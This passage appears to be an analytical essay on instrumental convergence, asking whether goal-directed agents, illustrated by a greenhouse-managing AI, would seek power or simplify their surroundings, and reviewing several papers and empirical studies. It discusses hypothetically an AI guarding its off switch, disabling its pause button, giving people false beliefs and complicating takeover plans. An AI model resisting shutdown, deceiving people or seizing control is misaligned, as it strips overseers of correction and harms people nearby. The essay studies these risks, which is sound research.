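When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, a reader raised the possibility that a bias towards leaving less to chance could be a bias towards getting rid of people, since people are hard to predict. Gallow replied with four cautions.

An agent can be biased towards an act and still be unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly choose neither. This caution is sound when an agent has many options that leave similar amounts to chance, but it would be weaker if one option left far less to chance than the rest, as holding the sunlight steady for ten days did.

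Gallow also points out that the theorem concerns the whole of history, not just the state of the world after the agent has finished. Even if a world without people were easier to predict, which Gallow doubts, the attempt to create it might not be. People would resist in ways the agent could not foresee, and its plan would have to depend on what they did. If the greenhouse system tried to drive its neighbours out of the valley, the unpredictable struggle would count against the plan, offsetting at least some of the advantage of the quiet years afterwards.

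The last caution is that Gallow also finds a different bias in random goals, towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers one of ten prizes each day and ends when the agent takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so nine in ten random goals favour waiting on the first day. Other people force an agent to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices, and this bias could protect people. Gallow does not know which of the two biases would be stronger in a real decision.

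A preference for having choices later can even lead an agent to take more risks. Gallow describes an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time it survives. If every complete plan is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will probably play at least once, because most plans begin with playing.

One commenter on the draft thought this approach missed how agents gain control. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by 1,000 numbers. An agent could make small changes to the numbers at each step, or improve its technology first and make larger changes later. The commenter expected most random goals to favour improving technology first. Gallow replied that more plans begin with gaining power but that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and did not know which effect would be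 larger. The commenter answered that nearly all of the best plans might begin with the same step even if, for any two plans, each was equally likely to be better than the other.

This is a fair criticism of comparing plans one at a time, though neither of them ran the model. It would also apply to stabilizing the environment if doing so made many good plans possible. But better technology gives the agent in this model more control over the 1,000 numbers, and a random goal doesn't tend to rank histories in which the numbers stay still above other histories. An agent with that control could make the world follow its plan exactly while changing every number at every step.

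### When similar worlds have similar values

Gallow's least realistic assumption is that the value of one world is independent of the value of another. Suppose the greenhouse system tosses a coin each morning, records the result and ignores it. The toss doubles the number of possible histories and reduces the magnitude of whatever the system does from 1 to 0.71. Under Gallow's assumptions, the coin matters as much to a random goal as anything else does, so a good harvest could have a very high value after heads and a very low value after tails. Under a goal about tomatoes, the harvest would have the same value either way.

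If worlds that share most of their features have similar values, averaging over them no longer cancels much of the variation in value, and the bias shrinks. Suppose the values of any two histories that could follow from the same act have a correlation of 0.9, while the values of histories that follow from different acts remain independent. The table shows how often the more certain act is then best.

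| Choice | Independent values | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome against a fair coin and four equal chances | 38% | 34% |
| Ten days of steady sunlight against two acts that leave it alone | 49% | 34% |

With three acts, 33 per cent would mean no bias. Most of the effect has disappeared, even in the example where it was largest.

Simple goals can remove the advantage of certainty. Suppose that value rises in direct proportion to hours of sunlight under half of all possible goals, and falls in direct proportion under the other half. The system can hold the sunlight at 8, 10 or 12 hours, or leave it to the weather, which averages 10 hours. Holding it at 12 is best for the first half of the goals, and holding it at 8 is best for the rest. A certain 10 hours is never best and always ties with the weather, although it has a magnitude of 1. The average value of the goals is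 the same for every level of sunlight, as Gallow requires, but the values of the different levels are closely related.

Related values do not always weaken a preference for certainty. If each extra hour of sunlight added less value under every goal, as it did under the concave goal earlier, every agent would prefer a steady 10 hours to the variable weather. The direction of the effect depends on the pattern in the goals, so we cannot derive it from a theorem that assumes no pattern.

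### Assuming less about the goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It requires only that the draw treat all outcomes alike and rule out no kind of goal, and that the agent not be indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions fit ignorance about an agent's goals better than Gallow's do, but they allow fewer predictions.

Tarsney's conditions do not even guarantee that half of all goals favour each of two acts. Suppose that exactly one of the three levels of sunlight, 8, 10 or 12 hours, has any value to the system, and that each is equally likely to be the one. If the valuable level is 10, the system does better by holding the sunlight there. Otherwise it does better by leaving the sunlight to the weather, which has an even chance of producing the valuable level. Two-thirds of these goals therefore favour variation.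 If instead exactly one level is bad and the other two are equally good, two-thirds of the goals favour steady sunlight. The conditions exclude draws that produce only goals like these, but they allow draws that come arbitrarily close to doing so.

Tarsney uses a similar contrast to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose. In one situation, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows the result with four possible outcomes.

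| The agent's goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Ruling out one of four outcomes leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each, an entropy of 1.58 bits. Favouring one outcome gives it a chance of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each, an entropy of 1.79 bits. The agent that is hard to please therefore chooses the less predictable option. Both distributions have a magnitude of 0.58, so Gallow's measure does not distinguish between them. The choice depends on whether the agent mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes or to obtain a few good ones.

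Tarsney also proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. In the simplest of Tarsney's senses, one position is more powerful than another if it gives the agent every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. Adjustable mirrors that can set the sunlight at 8, 10 or 12 hours are more powerful than leaving it to the weather, because the system could imitate the weather by tossing a coin. Mirrors welded in place at 10 hours are neither more nor less powerful than the weather, since each gives a distribution that the other doesn't. The theorem therefore implies that the agent will probably choose control over the sunlight, but not that it will probably choose to make the sunlight steady.

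Learning also counts as gaining power, because free information never removes an option and often adds some. A forecast can therefore make the greenhouse system more powerful without changing the weather. Tarsney's results give no general reason to prefer mirrors to forecasts.

Tarsney expects these results to predict most about agents that could obtain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximizes expected utility, though the sacrifices or risks involved in seeking it might still deter an agent. The results may predict very little when many agents compete and none can hope to control everything.

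Absolute power over the valley would let the system remove every disturbance it disliked and keep every one it liked, without necessarily taking anything from the neighbours. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would each give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open how often seeking power would then mean taking it from others.

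### From possible goals to actual agents

A theorem about most possible goals may not hold for the systems that developers will build. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises this problem for Turner's results, which count the ways of assigning values to outcomes. Thorstad grants that a resource may be useful for many goals, but points out that an agent must also find that the benefits of getting it outweigh the drawbacks. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

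Thorstad's Dreamland Problem shows how much a count of goals depends on how the options are described. In Turner's model, a robot can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Shutting down leads to a single state and each room leads to several, so most assignments of values favour a room. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The robot can move among these states but never leave them, and it does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments favour going there.

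A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but would also have to accept that developers could make a dangerous agent harmless by offering it a Dreamland. The more plausible reply is that a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, but a defender who says this gives up the assumption behind the count. Gallow's magnitude has the same weakness, since the greenhouse system's morning coin toss changed the magnitude of its acts without changing anything a grower would care about.

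Thorstad's other main objection is that counting the ways to swap the values of outcomes doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. Suppose someone values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but this doesn't mean that the person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of value assignments that favour a crime, without making the person much more likely to commit one. Similarly, the number of possible goals that favour steady weather is little evidence of how likely a given method of training is to produce such a goal.

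To support the claim that training can give AI systems sensible values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about how a more powerful agent would act. It also has little bearing on whether an agent would make its environment more predictable, because steadying the weather does not seem obviously wrong. The objection to counting goals doesn't depend on this evidence. If developers train the greenhouse system on crop yields, it will probably acquire a goal related to crops, and we will learn more from the curvature of that goal than from a count of all possible goals.

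Thorstad concludes that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about how AI systems work and learn. Gallow likewise calls for empirical research into what future AI systems will want, if they want anything. Their arguments show that we cannot predict whether an agent will be safe or leave its surroundings alone just from knowing that it has a goal. Neither author shows that future AI systems will do so.

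### Maximizing utility by shortening a description

The other result applies to every utility function over a finite set of outcomes, so it does not depend on how the goal is chosen. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the idea that an agent pushes the world into a small set of states. For example, a builder can begin with lumber in many arrangements and end with a house each time. If a code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain the house and long ones to worlds that don't, building the house shortens the world's description.

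An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe an outcome with probability p, which is also the outcome's surprise. To turn a utility function into a code, let each outcome's preferred probability be

2^utility ÷ (the sum of 2^utility over all outcomes).

Each extra unit of utility then doubles an outcome's preferred probability and shortens its description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length. The greenhouse systems with fixed expectations about sunlight were minimizing the same quantity when they tried to keep their average surprise low.

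Suppose the system gives a utility of 2.17 to a day with 8 or 12 hours of sunlight and a utility of 0 to a day with 10. Raising 2 to these powers gives 4.5, 4.5 and 1, which add up to 10, so the preferred probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A day with 8 or 12 hours of sunlight takes 1.15 bits to describe, and a day with 10 takes 3.32.

The expected length of the description always splits into two parts:

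expected length = entropy + distance from the preferred distribution.

The entropy is that of the distribution the agent actually produces. The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the code suits the preferred distribution instead of the actual one. Neither part can be negative, so Wentworth reads the agent's objective as making the world both more predictable and more like the preferred distribution. On this reading, every agent that maximizes expected utility seems to have predictability as a goal in itself.

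| What the system brings about | Entropy | Distance | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours for certain | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 8 or 12 hours with equal probability | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| The preferred distribution itself | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 10 hours for certain | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Given a choice between leaving the weather alone and fixing the sunlight at 10 hours, the system leaves the weather alone, even though that option has one bit of entropy and the other has none. Fixing the sunlight at 12 hours removes that bit of entropy but increases the distance by exactly one bit, so the system gains nothing. The system doesn't benefit from certainty itself because the two parts of the formula always offset each other in this way. An agent that maximizes expected utility compares average description lengths, and the description length for each outcome depends only on that outcome's utility.

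The table also shows that the agent does not want to match its preferred distribution. Matching it would mean a 10-hour day one time in ten, and the agent would rather have none. The distribution records only how much the agent likes each outcome, so it is not a target, despite its name.

The split between entropy and distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling all the utilities leaves the system's choices unchanged but shifts the preferred probabilities to about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The entropy of the weather is still 1 bit, but its distance from the preferred distribution falls from 0.15 bits to about 0.04. If the entropy part measured how strongly an agent wanted predictability relative to its other goals, rescaling the utilities would change that strength even though the agent's choices stayed the same.

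### Holding the entropy fixed

Wentworth's essay includes a way to remove the entropy part. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die determine an outcome. We can describe this as though the agent always tosses the coin and rolls the die, then chooses which result to use. If the description includes both results, its entropy is the same whichever the agent chooses. The utility function ignores the added details, so the agent's choices do not change.

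The description of the greenhouse can also include the state of the sky. Half of all days are cloudy and half are clear. Without the mirrors and shades, cloudy days have 8 hours of sunlight and clear days have 12. With them, every day has 10 hours, but the sky still varies.

| Sunlight in the valley | Entropy of sky and sunlight | Distance | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the weather | 1 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
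| Fixed at 10 hours | 1 | 3.32 | 4.32 |

Both descriptions are one bit longer than before, and they still differ by 2.17 bits. The system makes the same choice, but there is no longer any entropy for it to reduce. The same agent can therefore appear to seek predictability under one description and not another, so the formula cannot show that it actually does.

The added sky plays the same role as the coin that the system tossed and ignored. Under Wentworth's method, the added details have no influence on utility, so adding them doesn't change the agent's choices. Under Gallow's method of drawing goals at random, they matter as much as anything else, so adding them makes an act less likely to be a random agent's favourite.

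### Goals without an upper limit

Wentworth's equivalence between maximizing utility and minimizing description length is hard to apply to unbounded utility functions. A description can't have fewer than zero bits, so there should be a best possible world, the one with the shortest description. But an agent that always prefers more tomatoes has no best world. A review of Wentworth's essay notes that the proof assumes a finite number of possible worlds.

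Suppose each tomato has a utility of 1 and the valley can hold at most n tomatoes. A world with k tomatoes then takes about n + 1 − k bits to describe. A valley full of tomatoes takes about 1 bit, and an empty one takes about n + 1. As n grows without limit, so does the description length for any fixed number of tomatoes, and the preferred probabilities all shrink to zero.

Harvests can still be compared, since one more tomato always saves one bit. We can therefore keep the equivalence by counting only differences in description length between worlds. But then there is no preferred distribution for the world to resemble, and every actual distribution is infinitely far from the limit. The repaired equivalence still ranks the agent's options correctly. However, we can no longer describe an agent with an open-ended goal as making the world fit a model, and open-ended goals are the ones for which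 people most fear unlimited expansion.

### Histories and their contents

Gallow's magnitude and Wentworth's entropy both measure uncertainty over complete outcomes, such as whole histories of the valley, not how many different things a history contains. A plan certain to fill the valley with tomatoes has a magnitude of 1 and an entropy of zero, and so does a plan certain to plant forty crops in a particular arrangement and change it every spring. In Gallow's model, a random goal is equally likely to favour either plan.

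A uniform valley does not necessarily have the shorter description in Wentworth's sense either. The code comes from the agent's utility function, so a valley with forty crops has a shorter description than a uniform one if the agent values it more.

Uniformity sometimes makes histories more predictable. In the earlier example of a hundred beds, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, planting a single crop vulnerable to one blight left only two possible records of success and failure. That distribution has a magnitude of 0.91, compared with about 0.00005 for a hundred unrelated crops. In Gallow's model, this difference would count heavily in favour of the single crop when the system had several other options. It would count just as heavily in favour of any other way of making the failures predictable, such as curing the diseases and keeping all hundred crops.

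## Whether the tendency depends on assuming fixed outcomes

Neither random goals nor the link between utility and description length gave agents a general preference for a predictable world. If nearly all agents still tend to simplify their surroundings, the cause must be something they share besides having a goal. It could be limited computing power, or the need to carry out long plans in which some steps work only under steady conditions.

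A rival explanation is that the tendency comes from how people have modeled agents. Ashby's regulator succeeds if it keeps outcomes within an acceptable set. Removing possible disturbances can never make this harder, so anyone who models an agent as a regulator will find that a less varied world suits it at least as well. This conclusion partly restates the definition of a regulator, and it doesn't follow for a grower who earns more from a mix of dull and bright days than from a steady average.

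### Fewer interacting parts

Sotala (2016) proposed in *Simplifying the environment* that making the environment simpler and more predictable is a convergent instrumental goal. The more interacting parts an environment has, the harder it is to predict. Go is harder than chess, for example, because it allows more moves and a single stone can change the whole game. An agent in a simpler environment could manage with less computation, so Sotala treats simplifying as part of the broader drives to acquire resources and to think better.

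This argument does not depend on the curvature of V. Steadier sunlight would take less computation to predict even if the grower gained nothing else from it. But the argument favours reducing interactions, which can be done without reducing variety. Separating things so that they don't affect one another can save more computation than removing some of them. Suppose the greenhouse system tracks 20 things in the valley, each with two possible states. If they can all affect one another, the system may have to consider about a million combinations. Removing ten of them would leave 1,024. Dividing the 20 into four groups of five that don't affect one another would leave 32 combinations per group, or 128 in all, and all 20 would still be free to vary.

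Reducing variety also can't save more computation than the agent uses, and an agent can often use less by adopting a coarser model. In one of Sotala's own examples, programmers do something similar when they add layers of software that hide the details underneath. The details are still there, but the programmers no longer have to think about them.

Sotala's other examples include insurance, dislike of change, and buildings with controlled indoor conditions. A commenter replied that risk aversion alone could explain the first two, and that habits and conventions save effort. Sotala accepted these points. Not every agent is averse to risk, so these examples are not evidence of an incentive that all agents share.

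Another example was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that supposedly gave up points to make the game easier to compute. Sotala had seen people explain its narrow wins this way but knew of no citable source. A threshold goal would explain the same behaviour. If a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty, a player who is ahead should avoid variation and one who is behind should seek it. Sotala lists the second case as an exception, because losing players sometimes complicate the game to confuse their opponents and in the hope of getting lucky. Apart from the wish to confuse the opponent, the supposed rule and its exception both follow from the threshold, regardless of the players' computing power.

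Sotala's other exception is an agent that handles complexity better than its competitors and so has a reason to preserve or increase it. This exception may include the systems that cause most concern, because a highly capable AI would presumably handle complexity better than its human opponents. Sotala doubts that such an AI would need to make the whole world more complex, since the world is already complex enough to make any takeover plan unreliable. But Sotala thinks the AI might complicate the parts of a plan that an opponent could otherwise predict. Whether an agent benefits from simplicity therefore depends partly on whether nature or its rivals are the greater difficulty.

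### Order that helps an agent plan

Sotala drew a parallel with earlier research on AI planning. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, asked what it would mean for an agent to impose order on its surroundings so that it could learn and plan better. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, observed that researchers had assumed agents exploit the regularities they find. An agent that deals with the same world for a long time can also create and maintain regularities.

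*The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995) describes several kinds of stability that agents can enforce. The table shows how the six kinds that Sotala quotes apply to the greenhouse.

| What stays stable | Example in the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| Location | Every tool goes back to the same hook |
| Schedule | Watering starts at six each morning |
| Availability of resources | The system reorders plant feed before it runs out |
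| Goals that go together | The system checks for pests whenever it waters |
| Use of plans | One planting plan serves in most years |
| Cues | A red tag marks a bed that needs attention |

Most of these constrain the agent's own behaviour. The system can return its tools to their hooks regardless of the weather or what its neighbours are growing. But the availability of resources can depend on other people. According to Hammond, Converse and Grass, the agent would ideally enforce the supply so well that it never had to ask whether the resource was there. If the feed came from the neighbours' farms, this could mean controlling what the neighbours did.

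Kirsh's *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* gives reasons to expect such control of the environment to be selective. An animal can adapt to its environment, move to another, or redesign the one it has. Redesign changes a "task environment", the states and actions that matter for one task, and a change that helps with that task can be harmful overall. A chimpanzee that leaves a good stone beside a nut tree doesn't have to search for another, but the stone may also attract predators.

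Redesign does not always simplify the environment, either. Kirsh's examples of redesign include tools, which can add choices. An animal can also make a task easier by avoiding its hard cases. A bird that rejects a poor nesting site does this without changing the site. These examples give much more support to the claim that shaping one's surroundings is useful for many goals than to the claim that it reduces variety.

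### Steady parts inside an open-ended plan

A better argument for a near-universal tendency starts from what long plans require. The forum essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links success at long tasks to a habit of returning to a target whatever obstacles appear. An agent that doesn't value stability for its own sake could still set itself many such targets while carrying out a long plan.

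Suppose the greenhouse system now wants to make as many jars of tomato sauce as possible. Each jar takes one unit of every input, such as tomatoes, glass and salt, so output equals the supply of whichever input is scarcest. Each input arrives at a rate of 8 or 12 units a day with equal probability, independently of the others, and the system cannot store anything. If there are n inputs, all of them reach 12 with probability 1/2ⁿ. Otherwise at least one is at 8. Average output is therefore

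8 + 4/2ⁿ.

| Number of inputs | Average output when supplies vary | Output when each supply is 10 | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.004 | 10 | 1.996 |

The system still values each additional jar equally, however many it has. It gains from steady supplies because extra glass cannot make up for missing tomatoes. It therefore has good reason to build regulators with fixed targets, such as a pump that holds the water pressure constant or a supply line that delivers 10 units a day. This means that agents without fixed final goals can also benefit from stability.

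The factory, though, needs its inputs to match. If all the supplies rose and fell together, output would average 10 without any stabilizing. A warehouse that stored surpluses for lean days would also bring average output close to 10, and interchangeable ingredients would reduce the problem further. None of these remedies would change the outside world.

The system also keeps its targets only as long as it keeps the plan they serve. If it finds a way to make a thousand jars a day, it will abandon the old supply line and may demolish the factory. An open-ended maximizer therefore keeps changing its targets, unlike a thermostat, which pursues one temperature indefinitely. Conditions could be very steady inside its buildings while there is constant upheaval outside them.

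### Many values and endless obstacles

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that a single fixed goal governing every decision is incompatible with an intelligence flexible enough for an open-ended world. Most arguments for instrumental convergence assume an agent that has both. Evolved organisms judge situations through many partly independent mechanisms, such as pain, hunger and fear, which direct attention to what matters and are never combined into a single score. An agent that tried to rate every possible course of action by one utility function would have more possibilities to examine than any computer could handle. Even chess, with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns, allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

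Heylighen applies this to the supposed instrumental goal of eliminating obstacles. A paperclip maximizer would have to consider an endless list of obstacles, including hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and software bugs. Its remedies would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust, and replacing the metal with concrete causes other problems. Heylighen concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could eliminate all possible obstacles.

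That conclusion is true, but an agent can benefit from removing some obstacles without being able to list them all. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. An agent that can't foresee what will go wrong has an additional reason to prefer surroundings where less can go wrong, such as a sealed chamber instead of an open field. It has a similar reason to keep spare parts and a repair crew, which help with unforeseen problems. The termite example is a reason to prefer the repair crew, because each attempt to remove a source of trouble may introduce another.

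Heylighen bases the claim about many values on Ashby's later work, in which achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. This makes an obsession with paperclips less likely, but it also brings back fixed outcomes, because each limit is a kind of target. An agent with many limits may gain more than an agent with one from removing a shared cause of disturbance, as the greenhouse system did when it had to protect soil moisture as well as light.

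Having many limits also discourages drastic action. Suppose the system cares about 20 other variables, including the number of bees, the acidity of the soil and the goodwill of its neighbours. If a glass roof over the valley has an independent one-in-ten chance of pushing each of them out of range, the chance that it upsets at least one is 88 per cent. For a lamp that could affect only two of them, with the same odds for each, the chance is 19 per cent. Heylighen makes the same point about organisms, whose competing concerns discourage extreme solutions. But this protects only what the system values. If it didn't value its neighbours' goodwill, it wouldn't count the possible loss of that goodwill as a reason against building the roof.

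*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a different reply to the argument from many values. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their wish to improve the world may have no limit, in which case their preferences as a whole have no limit either. Likewise, an AI with many goals would want the universe's remaining resources if there were even one goal it could never fully meet or be certain it had met, or if it wanted to defend something forever. The messier its goals, the more likely it is that at least one is of this kind.

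These three cases affect variety differently. The insatiable preference leads the agent to convert whatever it can use, and the search for certainty mainly leads it to check more. Only the wish to defend something gives the agent a direct reason to make its surroundings safer and steadier.

The argument also depends on how an AI combines its goals. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* distinguishes weighted compromises, in which an AI weighs its goals against one another in all circumstances, from if-else compromises, in which different goals apply in different circumstances. In a weighted compromise, an AI that has satisfied its other goals could spend all the remaining resources on one insatiable goal. In an if-else compromise, the insatiable goal might apply only while the AI is doing a particular job. A standing limit, such as leaving the neighbours' land alone, would also still restrain the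 AI after it had satisfied its other goals.

### Goals that contain variety

Some goals require a varied world. Suppose the system wants the thousand species now living in the valley to survive. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out in any year, about 905 will be left after a century, on average. If the system could cut that chance to one in a hundred thousand by controlling disease, hunting and fire, the average would be 999.

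This agent has a fixed target and, as the regulator model predicts, a strong reason to remove threats, but it would oppose making the valley uniform. It might turn a wild meadow into a botanical garden with a labelled bed for each species, which is more predictable than the meadow but no less diverse. Some pines release most of their seeds only after a fire, so the agent might have to keep some fires and choose when they happen.

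The incentive depends heavily on the exact goal. An agent that wanted to preserve these particular species would have a reason to stop them from evolving into others, while one that valued the number of species would welcome new ones. If frozen seeds and embryos counted as survival, the agent could put all thousand species in a vault and plant the valley with tomatoes.

Other goals could also change what the system preserved. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people who want to preserve nature might still alter it to reduce the suffering of animals. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change them somewhat. If the greenhouse system valued both beetles and tomatoes, it might breed beetles that no longer ate tomatoes. All thousand species in the valley would survive, but the ways they lived would be less varied.

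An agent that values other people's options is a harder test. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the first version of the proposal for an AI that increases human power, includes a small gridworld experiment in which a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. A robot learned to increase the person's power without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, which made more outcomes possible in the gridworld.

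The same robot would not offer people unlimited choice. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes as the number of options grows. If each option serves a different goal, the robot would offer about

(e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ is the power to which the robot raises each probability of success. Suppose a neighbour with a β of 3 can choose what the system does with a plot of land, and ζ has the suggested value of 2. The best number of options is then 19.

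| Options | Chance that the neighbour gets the one wanted | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 |

Part of this preference for order comes from ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set above 1 so that the robot would try to reduce uncertainty. With a value of 1, the robot would no longer rate two certain goals above four goals that each have an even chance, and the formula for the number of options would give no upper limit. The designers therefore chose how far the robot would trade variety for reliability, since a goal about other people's options did not determine this by itself.

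Some of the robot's other incentives could make people more predictable without reducing their options. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow social norms that help people coordinate and to make commitments about its own behaviour. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. It might also disable its pause button, they warn, if it is confident that it is useful.

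### How far local stabilizing spreads

A system that needs stable conditions has a reason to shield whatever depends on them, but whether it also has a reason to control the wider environment depends partly on scale. Suppose tomato plots are square and need walls to keep out the wind. A hundred scattered plots need 400 lengths of wall, four for each plot, but the same plots arranged in one ten-by-ten block need only 40. If controlling the region's wind took as much effort as building 4,000 lengths of wall, it would be worthwhile for a system with more than a thousand scattered plots, but a system with a single square block would need more than a million plots.

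An agent can therefore gather its operations together to postpone the point at which it would gain from controlling the source of a disturbance. An agent with a bounded goal might never reach that point. An open-ended maximizer might eventually reach it, but by then it would have covered a million plots with tomatoes, and that conversion would already have caused most of the loss of variety.

Walls can't stop some disturbances, such as a distant person with access to the off switch or a rival AI that can break into the greenhouse's computers. If the system can't protect its switch or its software, it can only try to influence the source of the disturbance. A system that stabilizes its local environment is therefore most likely to extend that effort to distant people and machines that could interfere deliberately.

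Large interventions can also make the world less predictable. Sotala notes that an AI could use existing human research to understand the world as it is, whereas destroying existing systems would create conditions nobody had studied. People often make their surroundings easier to manage by adding structure, such as houses and insurance contracts.

### Which goals AI systems are likely to have

The size of the danger depends on whether AI systems acquire open-ended goals, wishes to defend something indefinitely, or limited goals that end with a task. Young (2026), in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in February, suggested three ways in which the first kind could arise:

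- Developers might train a capable model on tasks that have no end.
- They might reward it for accumulating something without a limit or a penalty for time.
- Training on limited tasks might produce a model that pursues an open-ended goal internally because doing so happens to work well on those tasks.

Young considered the last route very unlikely. The internal goal would have to last beyond each training episode, perform better than simpler habits, and persist despite any penalty for wasted computation.

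Young rejected two other explanations. Young argued that an agent has no reason to keep pursuing an instrumental goal once it has achieved the end that goal served. An agent could in theory pursue certainty forever, but Young saw no sign of this in current models, which behaved like satisficers. A commenter objected that many training objectives, such as being helpful, have no natural end. Young answered that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". The commenter thought they stopped mainly because of capability limits, such as losing track during long tasks, and that more capable models with the same values would behave more like maximizers.

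Both explanations could account for a model that stops. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see how stopping changes as capabilities improve under the same training objectives. The agents that kept querying a failing search tool are an exception to Young's description, but they weren't pursuing certainty either.

According to another reply on the forum, AI systems could pursue open-ended goals without any accident in training, because people may simply ask capable systems to take open-ended action to improve the world, and the systems may do it. This seems the most direct of the proposed routes, because it requires only that someone want such a system and that the system follow instructions. It also fits Heylighen's view that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. Heylighen finds that reassuring, but users can supply open-ended goals. They can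 also ask for stability, as anyone who puts an AI in charge of a power grid or a greenhouse probably would.

Unintended goals can be limited. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of an AI's unintended preferences may resemble hunger, which good people feel too but which could lead almost anyone to steal if there were no other way to eat. Developers could remove the motive to misbehave by satisfying such preferences. An agent with only such preferences would gain little from reshaping the world as long as it had a secure supply of what it wanted, though it might have a reason to protect that supply.

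Existing models' behaviour gives limited evidence about these possibilities. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs of language-model agents that were given no task. None of the agents asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is evidence against a strong built-in drive to acquire power in those agents, but an instrumental incentive would normally appear only when an agent had a goal.

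Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family the same question or coding task many times, usually at least 30. They then divided the error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. Their measure of incoherence is

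variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Incoherence is scored from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average. In every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions. This was true even when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same problem, which were about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

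Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a failing greenhouse system would be more likely to set a different wrong temperature each day than to work steadily towards controlling the valley's weather, and its errors would be another source of disturbance for its neighbours. But their incoherence measure is the share of a model's errors that comes from inconsistency, so a very accurate model can score high while making few mistakes. The tests also had known correct results and didn't include agents that could reshape their surroundings over months.

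*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their assigned goals when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure to do something else. They seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the run. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected similar copying when their models far exceeded the targets they were supposed to maintain.

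Such agents would be poor at maintaining a supply line and even worse at maintaining a climate. Developers who want AI systems to complete long projects therefore have a commercial reason to make them more consistent. One method is already available, since Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. A more consistent agent would be better at returning to its intermediate targets after each disturbance and at staying within any limits its developers had successfully taught it.
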